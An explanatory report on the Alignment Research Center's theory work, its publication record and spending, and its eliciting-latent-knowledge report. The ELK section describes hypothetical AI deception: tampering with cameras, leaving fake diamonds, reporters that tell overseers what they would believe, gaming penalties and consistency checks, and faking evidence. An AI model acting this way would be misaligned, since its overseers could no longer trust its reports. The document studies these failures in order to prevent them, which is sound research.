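# The Alignment Research Center's theory work and how alignment theory nonprofits show progress with few peer-reviewed papers

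## The Alignment Research Center and its theory programme

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it intend. The problem exists because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train a neural network, a very large mathematical function, by adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until its outputs score well, and they cannot tell from the weights why the resulting system performs well. On its home page, ARC warns that present techniques, scaled up to large enough computers and datasets, would lead to "severe misalignment", and that powerful models could cause harm if they tried to manipulate and deceive people.

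Most people who work on alignment run experiments. They vary how models are trained and watch how their behaviour changes, build monitors to catch bad behaviour, or test finished models for signs of it. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, thinks well of this work, but in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He regards ARC's approach as the best single backup plan for that case.

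ARC is a theory nonprofit, meaning a donor-funded organisation whose main product is conceptual or mathematical work on alignment rather than experiments or policy. A physicist who spent two weeks there in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ARC runs much like an academic computer science lab, with projects, regular meetings, papers and talks, and that the daily work consists of arguing at a whiteboard over some hard problem in combinatorics. Unlike a mathematics department, whose goal is theorems, ARC is funded by donors who value theorems only as a means of lowering the chance of catastrophe.

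### From one researcher to two organisations

Christiano earned his doctorate at Berkeley and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led alignment research and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. He left in January 2021 and announced ARC that April. "For now it's just me," he wrote in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), and said he wanted to build a small team to work on theory. ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, when it advertised for more that December in *ARC is hiring!* (2021).

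ARC soon added a second team, run by Beth Barnes, to test whether AI models could do dangerous things. Barnes was hiring by September 2022, according to the dates in LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an index of forum posts about the organisation, and in March 2023 she published an account of the team's tests on GPT-4 and Claude. According to METR's list of updates, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a separate nonprofit called METR. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors can easily see from the same list that their money funds evaluations of named models before release and reviews of named companies' risk reports. The theory team, which kept the ARC name, has no output that donors can identify as easily.

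On 16 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). He worked there on evaluating the most capable AI models. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it.

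On 4 August 2026 Christiano announced his return to ARC as executive director, with Jacob Hilton remaining as vice president of research. He still spends one day a week at CAISI, and in September he also took on a role at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's more exact account is that he joined its board and safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

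The Alignment Research Center (ARC) remains very small, listing five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer), one person in operations, and a board of three that includes Christiano. It usually hires by inviting people to spend ten weeks as visiting researchers and keeping those who suit. This lets ARC judge recruits by watching them work instead of counting their publications, but few outsiders can judge ARC in the same way.

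### The programme in four steps

ARC's stated target has changed over the years. In an older self-description, *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, ARC said it was working on "formalizing explanations of neural network behaviors"; in the present one, it says it is working on outperforming random sampling. Both refer readers to the same 2021 report for the wider agenda.

That report, which ARC published in December 2021, named the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer. For example, a burglar might tamper with a security camera so that only the AI's internal workings show the break-in. ARC worked on the problem theoretically. Its researchers would propose a training method and reject it as soon as anyone could describe a plausible way it could fail. This let them consider many ideas quickly,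 at the risk of missing methods that would work on the networks people actually build. Three years later Hilton wrote, in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), that ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the report. The problem remained, as did the idea that solving it may require knowing why a network gives a particular answer.

ARC therefore set out to define precisely what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour. Its preprint of November 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, started from the informal reasoning that mathematicians use when they have no proof. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), but mathematicians expect that there are, because primes are common enough that the pairs would never run out if the primality of one number were independent of the primality of the number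 two above it. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It supports an estimate without proving it, and a further argument can overturn it. ARC wants heuristic arguments about neural networks, written in a formal language that an algorithm can read. People would not need to understand them, and an explanation could be as large as the network itself. Most interpretability research, by contrast, looks for partial explanations that people can follow. Christiano describes two assumptions behind the plan. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second, which he thinks much riskier, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was.

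The first use for such explanations would be to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe. Suppose a developer runs a model on a million random inputs and sees no catastrophe. The true rate is then probably below a few in a million, but a model that answers billions of requests could still fail catastrophically thousands of times. Eric Neyman, who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022, gives a toy case in *Competing with sampling* (2025). An output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it, while measuring the conditions one at a time takes about three million. But if whatever causes one condition also causes the other two, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, and the estimate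 would be too low by a factor of a trillion. An explanation therefore has to justify treating the conditions as independent. Hilton reported that when ARC tried similar methods on small language models in 2024, they beat plain sampling but did not beat methods that search directly for dangerous inputs.

Since 2025 ARC has pursued a narrower goal of estimating a network's average output by analysing its weights, and doing so better than sampling does with the same amount of computation. Neyman prefers this goal to ARC's earlier ones because it is more concrete and closer to a useful application. ARC conjectures that, given a short explanation of the network, one can always at least match sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Sampling also gives outsiders a benchmark for judging ARC's progress. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*,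 a preprint from May 2026, presents algorithms that outperform sampling on one simple kind of network, with wide layers and random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it contains no deception to detect. The result concerns the estimation method, and large trained networks are a harder case.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives Winer's own view, not ARC's, of how the pieces should one day fit together. Researchers would monitor a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. They would turn that record into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to work out how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce that frequency. The estimator is the most developed of these parts. Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of recording structure. ARC has spent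 very little time on real-world data, as opposed to inputs from a known random distribution. It also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which would be directly relevant to deception, but nobody has managed to state that hope as a precise conjecture.

### What a paper is for

ARC publishes its work in several forms, which computer scientists treat differently. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the repository arXiv, without acceptance by referees. ArXiv's moderators check that a submission belongs there and looks like research, but not whether it is correct. Peer-reviewed output means papers accepted by a journal or by a conference that referees full papers. Journals matter more in most sciences, but in computer science the big annual conferences carry much of the prestige. Authors submit a complete paper by a deadline, several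 referees read it over some weeks, the authors reply, and the organisers reject most submissions. Journals are slower and may ask for several rounds of revision.

A workshop, typically a short meeting held alongside a conference, accepts shorter or unfinished papers after a lighter review, and acceptance there does not count as peer review in this sense. Forum posts go through no formal review. ARC publishes on its own blog and cross-posts to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where readers argue in the comments. The LessWrong post that announced the 2021 report drew 90 comments. The same work can appear in several of these forms, and a preprint often becomes a conference paper months later with little change to the text.

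Few of ARC's papers have been peer reviewed, yet it asks for money, staff and trust. Donors need evidence besides the word of experienced researchers, who disagree about where effort should go. In August 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC would probably grow rapidly, and he urged readers who care about AI safety to consider working there, though he gave the project only about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. He did not expect readers to find it obvious that success would solve the heart of the alignment problem, and he based his own confidence on "having spent a very long time thinking about alignment". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that he had quit his job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

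The usual thing to ask for is a refereed paper, and people expect three things from it.

One function of peer review is error checking, in which a competent reader with no stake in the result looks for mistakes. How many it catches depends on the kind of work. A referee can follow a short proof line by line but will seldom do so for a very long one, and there is no settled procedure for refereeing an argument about how some future AI might deceive its trainers. Some errors can be found without a referee. If researchers claim that their algorithm beats sampling, anyone who has the code can run both and compare.

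A refereed paper also signals quality to people who cannot judge the work themselves. A donor who cannot follow the mathematics can still recognise the name of a conference, and a young mathematician choosing between ARC and a university post knows that later employers will look for the same names. ARC's informal output is a poor signal to such people, because praise in a forum thread means very little to readers who don't know the commenters.

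Publication also creates a record, a fixed text with a date and authors that other researchers can find and cite ten years later. A preprint on arXiv serves this purpose about as well as a journal article, since arXiv keeps every version. ARC released its 2021 report as a Google document, which its owner can edit or delete at any time.

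## What has been published, where, and how long it took

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) blog is the most complete record of the organization's theory work, with 28 posts since December 2021. ARC announces its papers there, so the blog covers preprints as well as informal writing. Nineteen of the posts present ARC's own research. Of the other nine, two advertise jobs, six announce contests or name the winners, and one links to a series by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi about obstacles in ARC's plans.

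A paper and the post announcing it count as one piece. Each piece is classified by the form in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) first released it, so a preprint that a conference later accepts still counts as a preprint. Informal posts count too, because ARC treats them as publications. In October 2024, ARC reviewed its "most significant pieces of published research", and three of the eight entries were blog posts that announced no paper. The count excludes work by the former evaluations team and anything staff published only on forums, such as Christiano's August 2026 announcement.

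The 19 pieces differ greatly in how polished they are. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is written like a mathematics paper, with definitions, conditions and a stated open problem. Days later ARC posted *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano introduced as "not a polished product intended to be understandable to many people". The preprint *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) returns to the 2022 paper's open problem and proposes one more condition that a good estimator should meet.

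| Date | Output | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | Report on eliciting latent knowledge | Training an AI to report what it knows | Shared document |
| Dec 2021 | *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* | Other researchers' ideas and how they might fail | Blog post |
| Nov 2022 | *Formalizing the presumption of independence* | What a heuristic estimator should satisfy | Preprint |
| Nov 2022 | *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* | Flagging outputs produced for an unusual reason | Blog post |
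| Dec 2022 | *Finding gliders in the game of life* | A toy example of the same approach | Blog post |
| Dec 2022 | *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* | Whether finding explanations is feasible | Blog post |
| Dec 2022 | A follow-up to that post | Whether telling mechanisms apart is feasible | Blog post |
| 2024 | *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* | A way to score explanations | Blog post |
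| 2024 | *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* | Hidden triggers in models | Preprint |
| Sep 2024 | *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* | Failures too rare to sample | Blog post |
| Oct 2024 | *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* | Estimators that cannot predict their own errors | Preprint |
| Oct 2024 | *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* | Experiments on small language models | Preprint |
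| Oct 2024 | *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* | Overview | Blog post |
| 2025 | *A computational no-coincidence principle* | Whether striking regularities always have an explanation | Blog post |
| Nov 2025 | *Competing with sampling* | Progress update | Blog post |
| Jan 2026 | *AlgZoo* | Tiny models that nobody has yet explained | Blog post |
| May 2026 | *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* | Beating sampling on random networks | Preprint |
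| 2026 | A post on expectations of random products | A wider family of estimation problems | Blog post |
| 2026 | *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* | Overview | Blog post |

By form, that makes one shared document, five preprints and thirteen blog posts.

The list can be checked against ARC's Form 990s, the yearly tax returns in which most American charities describe what they did with their money. For 2021, ARC named the report on eliciting latent knowledge. For 2022, according to the return reproduced by Intellispect, it named one paper and four posts, the same five pieces as in the table. For 2023, it named no publications. For 2024, according to Siviq, which also republishes these returns, it named work on rare outputs, backdoors and heuristic estimation, plus the overview, but not the two other posts from that year.

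A more generous count would include more work from that year. Each of those two posts came with a draft paper. One draft reported experiments on heuristic explanations, and the other described an approach to them based on analytically learning a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. No later post on the blog announces a finished version of either. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), is another borderline case. Its ninth chapter addresses the same problem as the 2022 preprint, in the simpler setting of logic circuits. Examiners read a thesis closely, but it is neither a refereed paper nor an ARC release.

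### Whether output has risen

ARC released seven pieces from December 2021 to the end of 2023, and twelve from January 2024 to early October 2026. The yearly rate rose modestly, from about three and a half to a little over four. Preprints rose more, from one to four. But three of those four preprints, and half of the twelve pieces, date from 2024. Output fell to two posts in 2025 and recovered to four pieces in the first nine months of 2026. With numbers this small, delaying one paper from December to January changes the trend.

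A piece's publication year is also a poor guide to when the work was done. In a November 2025 progress update on ARC's blog, Neyman wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since 2022. By the count, however, ARC published fewer pieces in 2025 than in any other full year except 2023, which would have suggested that it was slowing down. The May 2026 preprint is work toward the goal Neyman described in that update, so at least some of the progress he meant was probably not published until the following year.

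In the most extreme case, 2023, the Alignment Research Center posted three times on its blog, once to offer a prize for two algorithmic problems, once to hire, and once to close the prize without a complete solution. The theory team was still active. ARC said in its return for the year, which Siviq reproduces, that it had hired two staff, hosted five visiting researchers and run some proof-of-concept experiments, but it published nothing about those experiments at the time.

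### Staff and spending

Until 2024, ARC's total spending included its faster-growing evaluations team, so it overstates the cost of the theory work. ARC reported the two programmes separately in its 2023 and 2024 returns. Its 2021 return covers March to December, before the evaluations work began.

| Year | Preprints | Posts and shared documents | Theory programme | Whole organisation | Employees, both teams |
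|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 2 | $109,247 | $153,352 | 2 |
| 2022 | 1 | 4 | not separated | $1,425,170 | 8 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | $938,180 | $6,272,135 | 28 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 | $1,880,951 | $9,054,183 | 38 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | no return yet | no return yet | no return yet |
| 2026 (to Oct) | 1 | 3 | no return yet | no return yet | no return yet |

Theory accounted for 15 percent of ARC's spending in 2023 and 21 percent in 2024, so dividing total spending by the number of theory papers would overstate the cost per paper about fivefold in 2024. Half of ARC's 2024 spending was a single grant of $4,553,935 to METR, which took the evaluations programme with it when it finished separating from ARC in May 2024. METR itself spent $8.2 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, more than four times what ARC spent on theory.

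ARC's 2022 tax return gives only a lower bound on theory's share of spending. ARC paid Mark Xu, then its only salaried senior theorist, $365,792. It also gave $262,000 in grants, nearly all to individuals, in the year it held its contest on eliciting latent knowledge. If those grants were the contest prizes, theory took at least 44 percent of that year's spending. The headcount of eight is a poor measure of the theory team's size, because six of the people ARC hired in 2022 joined the evaluations project.

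The theory figures leave out shared management and fundraising costs, which were $1.17 million in 2023 and $0.53 million in 2024. With a proportional share of these costs, calculated without the METR grant, theory's full cost would be about $1.15 million in 2023 and $2.1 million in 2024.

Most of the money pays for people. The returns name highly paid staff, including two researchers in 2023 (Hilton and Xu) and five in 2024 (the same two plus Neyman, Matolcsi and Victor Lecomte). By then Hilton was ARC's president. The five earned a total of about $1.14 million in 2024, equal to three fifths of the theory programme's spending. ARC also hosted about eight visiting researchers that year. Of the five, only Hilton and Lecomte are still full-time researchers there in 2026.

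Christiano's work hardly appears in the spending because he took no salary in these four years. ARC reported that he worked 60 hours a week in 2021 and 2022, 40 in 2023, and 15 minutes as a board member in 2024. The early outputs therefore took more labour than the spending reflects. ARC produced the most outputs in 2024, when its founder was almost entirely absent, although papers that came out that year may owe a good deal to earlier work.

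In 2023 and 2024, the theory programme spent a total of $2.8 million and released three preprints and three posts. That is about $470,000 per piece, or $940,000 per preprint excluding the posts. These averages depend heavily on how ARC divides its work into papers. For example, the May 2026 preprint has six authors and a long technical supplement of proofs, and a university group might have split it into two or three papers.

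Donors still have reason to look at such figures. According to Siviq, ARC's net assets fell from $7.1 million at the end of 2023 to $3.3 million at the end of 2024. That $3.3 million would have paid for less than two years of theory work at the 2024 rate of spending, and ARC plans to grow.

### From first statement to paper

ARC often describes an idea publicly long before it publishes a paper built on it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* uses cumulant propagation, a technique that passes a statistical summary of the inputs through a network layer by layer. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had described the technique in an appendix to their November 2022 preprint, 42 months before this paper came out.

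Other ideas have taken anything from five weeks to a wait that has not yet ended:

| Idea | First public statement | Later paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare failures | Post on tail risk, Sep 2024 | Experiments on language models, Oct 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Competing with sampling | Progress update, Nov 2025 | Random networks, May 2026 | 6 months |
| Conditions for heuristic estimators | Preprint, Nov 2022 | Iterated expectations, Oct 2024 | 23 months |
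| Cumulant propagation | Appendix to a preprint, Nov 2022 | Random networks, May 2026 | 42 months |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Post, Nov 2022 | None of its own by Oct 2026 | Nearly 4 years so far |

Five weeks is too short to design, run and write up experiments on language models, so the work must have been well under way when the post appeared, and the gap reflects only when ARC chose to publish. The longer gaps are more informative because they begin with a question or method that ARC had already published.

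Mechanistic anomaly detection has gone longest without an ARC preprint that takes it as its main subject. ARC described it on 25 November 2022, according to LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index of forum posts on that problem. The 2024 backdoor paper studies an analogy to it. A related idea is to find the causes of a model's behaviour and use them to define what training should reward. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano admitted that ARC had not spent much time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations to be the harder part. He referred readers to an old post for the intuition, which shows that an informal post can remain ARC's main statement on a subject for years.

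Peer review also adds delay, but only to papers, so it can have delayed at most five of the nineteen pieces, the preprints. ARC puts little emphasis on where its work is published. In its October 2024 overview, it covers all its main research without naming a journal or conference.

The only clue to how long refereeing takes is a citation in the May 2026 preprint, which dates the experiments on rare outputs by Gabriel Wu and Hilton to 2025, although ARC released them in October 2024. A later year like this usually means that the citation is to a conference version. If so, that version appeared between two and fourteen months after the October 2024 release. Even fourteen months is far less than the three and a half years between the first description of cumulant propagation and the paper that used it. This thin evidence suggests that most of the time between an idea and a refereed paper goes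 into the research. The May 2026 preprint was only five months old in October 2026, too recent to add to the comparison.

Forum discussion is quicker, but ARC's papers get less of it than its contests do. LessWrong's index lists 52 comments on the 2023 offer of prizes for two algorithmic problems and 50 on the results of the contest on eliciting latent knowledge. The post linking to the 2022 preprint drew two comments, and the one on rare outputs drew none. Readers may find it easier to respond to a prize than to a proof. Few or no comments on a mathematical paper give no evidence that anyone has checked it.

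ARC also asks people to read its work before release. In its post on random networks, ARC thanks Geoffrey Irving and Jess Riedel, who are not on its staff, for their comments. Such readers may be as capable as any referee, but outsiders can't see what they checked or objected to. Their help therefore improves the work without giving outsiders much more reason to trust it.

### Work that the count misses

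Some research on ARC's questions comes from people who don't work there. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of this line of research, lists four outputs for 2025, twice the count above. The additional two are Matolcsi's critical series and a paper on a conjecture that ARC had published as a blog post. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson wrote the paper, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Their paper is a valuable sign for a theory group, because it means someone outside found the problem clear enough to work on, but a count of ARC's own papers leaves it out.

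ARC's work can't be cleanly separated from outside work. *AlgZoo*, which is counted here as ARC's, describes work by several ARC researchers, visitors and outside collaborators. ARC's 2024 return also lists $62,187 spent on research awards. A paper partly funded by such an award could appear under a university's name alone, and would then be missing from the count.

Outside surveys are biased too, toward work that is easy to understand. Arb Research, which runs the Shallow Review, processed every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post for its third annual survey, but spent only about two hours on each entry. Its reviewers say they try to include early and unclear work but generally fail, and end up with "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone could already write a paper. A group that spends most of a year trying to define its problem will look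 inactive in such a survey, as ARC would have in 2023.

A survey or a tally also gives every piece the same weight. A toy example from the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, counts as much as the May 2026 preprint, which has theorems and code that others can run. Neither method separates the directions that ARC still pursues from those it has given up, such as most of the approaches in the 2021 report.

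Output per researcher may soon become harder to interpret. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work and that its researchers already use AI extensively. ARC is hiring an engineer to speed up this automation, and planned to recruit more researchers within a few months. If both efforts succeed, the number of papers could rise steeply in 2027, and readers would need to know how much of the rise came from proofs taking less work and how much from better ideas.

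## Conceptual argument: the report on eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's first publication, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is the one least like a scientific paper. It contains no theorem or experiment. It describes a problem through an imaginary example, proposes solutions, and explains how each could fail. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu released it in December 2021. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, rather than at ARC.

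### The diamond in the vault

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has far too many sensors and anti-theft devices for the owner to operate, so an AI controls them. The owner can watch the room through a camera.

This AI is built around a predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge from some of these forecasts whether the diamond seems safe, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI can then search through action sequences and carry out the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

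The search is dangerous because it can choose actions that only appear to protect the diamond. Some let a thief take it and leave a convincing fake, while others tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To a person, the forecasts for these actions look the same as those for actions that do protect the diamond, so nothing in the search favours real protection. Extra cameras would help only until the AI found a way to fool those too, and ARC did not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than their own AI could defeat them.

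Yet the information people need is inside the predictor. To forecast correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must account for the rigged camera or the fake left behind. ARC calls this latent knowledge, information that a network uses but does not show in its output. ARC proposes giving the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer were "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

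The obvious way to train a reporter is on scenes that people fully understand. In these scenes, a weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough that the people labelling the scenes get every answer right. The developers then hope that the reporter will still answer truthfully about tampering that nobody can understand.

At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. ARC supposes that the predictor and the person both use a Bayes net, a web of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what and probabilities describe how. The predictor's web might have an entry for every point in space, recording what is there. The person's web might have one entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The first possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's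 web and gives the matching value from the person's web. The second, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

The two reporters give the same answers on every training scene, because the person's conclusion was true. Their scores are therefore equal and cannot steer training towards either one. They differ only when the AI devises a theft that nobody can detect. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Labelling errors would favour the human simulator, because it copies people's mistakes while the direct translator loses marks for correct answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set such errors aside for most of the report, but they still find no method that reliably produces the direct translator.

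### Builder and breaker

ARC describes its method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works there. The builder explains what a good reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent or that training would avoid the bad reporter. If neither argument works, the builder has to find a new strategy.

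The breaker's counterexample counts only if the AI understood the question, gave an answer that was plainly wrong about something concrete, and must have known the right answer. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake meets this standard, but someone replacing its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could disagree about whether that was a robbery. ARC calls this restricted problem the "narrow" version and hopes that solving it would be enough. If AI systems reliably kept people safe, people could settle the harder questions about what they want later.

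Neither player usually fills in every detail. ARC compares this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal because others could complete it, and treats a story that nobody can make precise as a failure. In a footnote, Christiano, Cotra and Xu say the method does for them roughly what proof does in theoretical fields and experiment does in empirical ones. That is a large role for a method with so few written rules. A later forum post, *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, points out that ARC's accounts of its method give little detail about what to do besides proposing solutions and generating counterexamples.

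The stories can fail under inspection. In the earlier post *My research methodology*, Christiano imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom, leaving people no way to find familiar objects in its calculations. He then noticed that the story was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. He replaced it with an AI whose concepts are merely lower-level or stranger than human ones, and decided that the original difficulty remained. So the method catches errors, but when one story fails, the breaker can often find a weaker version that is harder to rule out.

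### Three strategies and how they fail

One way to improve the reporter is to get labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers three of them and exploits one. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

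The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which imitates a tireless person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It finds number 9 and gives the same answer as the operator. It answers wrongly only when the predictor has missed the trick, and then the direct translator answers wrongly too. The new labels therefore don't favor the translator over the simulator. Later the AI might exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows, corrupting the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Checking for tricks that people can imagine would not uncover this, and the improved simulator would report that all was well.

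The builder might then use AI assistants to teach the operator new science. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope, but objects that training a network to predict well may still be a cheaper way to produce knowledge than any process people can follow. ARC's example is a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train. ARC wants a solution that costs only a little more than the unsafe system, because otherwise developers would have an economic reason to use the unsafe one. Within that budget, people's understanding might never catch up with what the predictor has learned.

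Another strategy keeps the labels unchanged and penalises reporters for how they reach their answers. Suppose the predictor works through events in order, calculating first what the robber does and only later what the camera shows. The robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which might later rip in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator also needs the later calculation of whether the screen rips, since that determines what a person would believe. ARC therefore considered penalising a reporter for all the predictor's calculations that it relies on, including the earlier ones that led to them. A second penalty, on the reporter's own calculations, would stop it from redoing the predictor's work itself.

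A more careful robber defeats this plan. Suppose he first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point in its calculations, the predictor has determined that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether he will steal it. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation during training, the penalty will favour it, and the reporter will answer "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the diamond is safe.

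The main text puts nine strategies through the game, counting the simple training method described above:

| Strategy | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on questions people can answer | The human simulator fits the same data |
| Let a human operator label their own tricks | The reporter imitates the most thorough possible human observer |
| Use AI to improve human understanding | Training may find knowledge more cheaply than science can |
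| Have people adopt the model that predicts best | That model may have no entry for "diamond" or "robber" |
| Penalise complexity | With a large enough predictor, translating is more complex than imitating a person |
| Penalise computation | Imitating a person may be cheap on the training questions |
| Penalise reliance on late calculations | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
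| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A bad reporter can check for its own predictor and talk nonsense to any other |
| Penalise inconsistency between answers | A bad reporter can learn to satisfy the checks |

ARC was less sure of three of these counterexamples than the table suggests, and they give reasons to doubt the strategies without refuting them. It thought the penalty on computation still offered much more hope than the strategies before it, since someone might find training questions on which honesty would take the least computation. It called its argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". In a footnote, it describes the case against the penalty for working with many predictors as not completely settled.

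### Why one failure is enough

ARC gives up a strategy after finding one plausible way it could fail because it worries about timing. A method that relies on people understanding what an AI does might work up to roughly human level and fail soon afterwards. Current models may be too weak to reveal the problem beforehand, and developers might have little time to find a replacement once it appeared. A method that worked regardless of how a network came to reason would remove that risk.

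Reasoning about the worst case is also fast, since ARC says it can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. ARC can use very simple examples, because a strategy meant to work for every predictor must work for simple ones. Real networks are unlikely to reason with a tidy Bayes net, but ARC considers it possible and expects messier networks to make honesty harder to achieve.

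The test doesn't distinguish a strategy that would work on nineteen out of twenty plausible networks from one that works on none, because both fail. Real networks may share some structure, produced by training, that makes the direct translator easy to find, but a breaker is free to imagine a network without it. Christiano concedes much of this in *My research methodology*. He writes that most possible techniques for avoiding severe misalignment depend on detailed facts about what networks learn, that a method that works regardless of those facts may be impossible, and that his failure stories involve networks unlike any that training would produce in practice. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter, so he wanted theory and experiments to go on in parallel.

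An appendix on what ARC would do if someone gave it a powerful AI and almost no time to prepare shows how much the rule excludes. ARC would train many reporters with different labels and penalties, and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. It would penalise complexity, computation and late calculations, and use consistency checks and AI help for the labellers, though the table lists a counterexample to each of these methods. ARC reasoned that a reporter that imitates people is unlikely to report tampering when people would not, so a report from even one reporter deserves attention. It thought this mixture might well work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to run their own searches for solutions. A developer who avoided these methods because of the counterexamples would give up what ARC itself considered the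 best available defence.

### A document open to comments

The report runs to about 250,000 characters, the length of a short book, with long appendices and 114 footnotes. Machine learning conferences usually limit the main text of a paper to around ten pages. Christiano, Cotra and Xu thanked Buck Shlegeris, Jon Uesato, Carl Shulman and "especially" Holden Karnofsky for discussions and comments.

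The LessWrong announcement is dated 14 December 2021. In the version on its own blog, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC invited questions for the rest of the month, "no matter how basic or confused". It hoped to explain how it judged progress in enough detail that readers could start doing this kind of research themselves.

People responded with their own strategies. ARC restated several of them in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* and described one or two ways each might fail, claiming only that the failures were possible. One idea was to install extra sensors, hide their readings from the predictor, and show them to the people answering the questions. ARC replied that the human simulator could guess those readings too. Another contributor, named only as Rohin, had privately sent ARC both a strategy and a counterexample to it, which suggests that people outside ARC could find counterexamples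 as well as propose strategies.

A further suggestion was to ask a second AI for an experiment that would expose tampering, but that AI could tamper with an untouched room and present the result as evidence. One might therefore trust only short experiments, assuming that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking evidence of it. ARC responded with a hypothetical case in which tampering that takes an AI 10N + 100 steps can be exposed in N steps. Tampering that took 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose, but tampering that took 1,100 steps takes 100. ARC concluded that this was longer than tampering from scratch, so the room with the most extensive tampering would look the safest.

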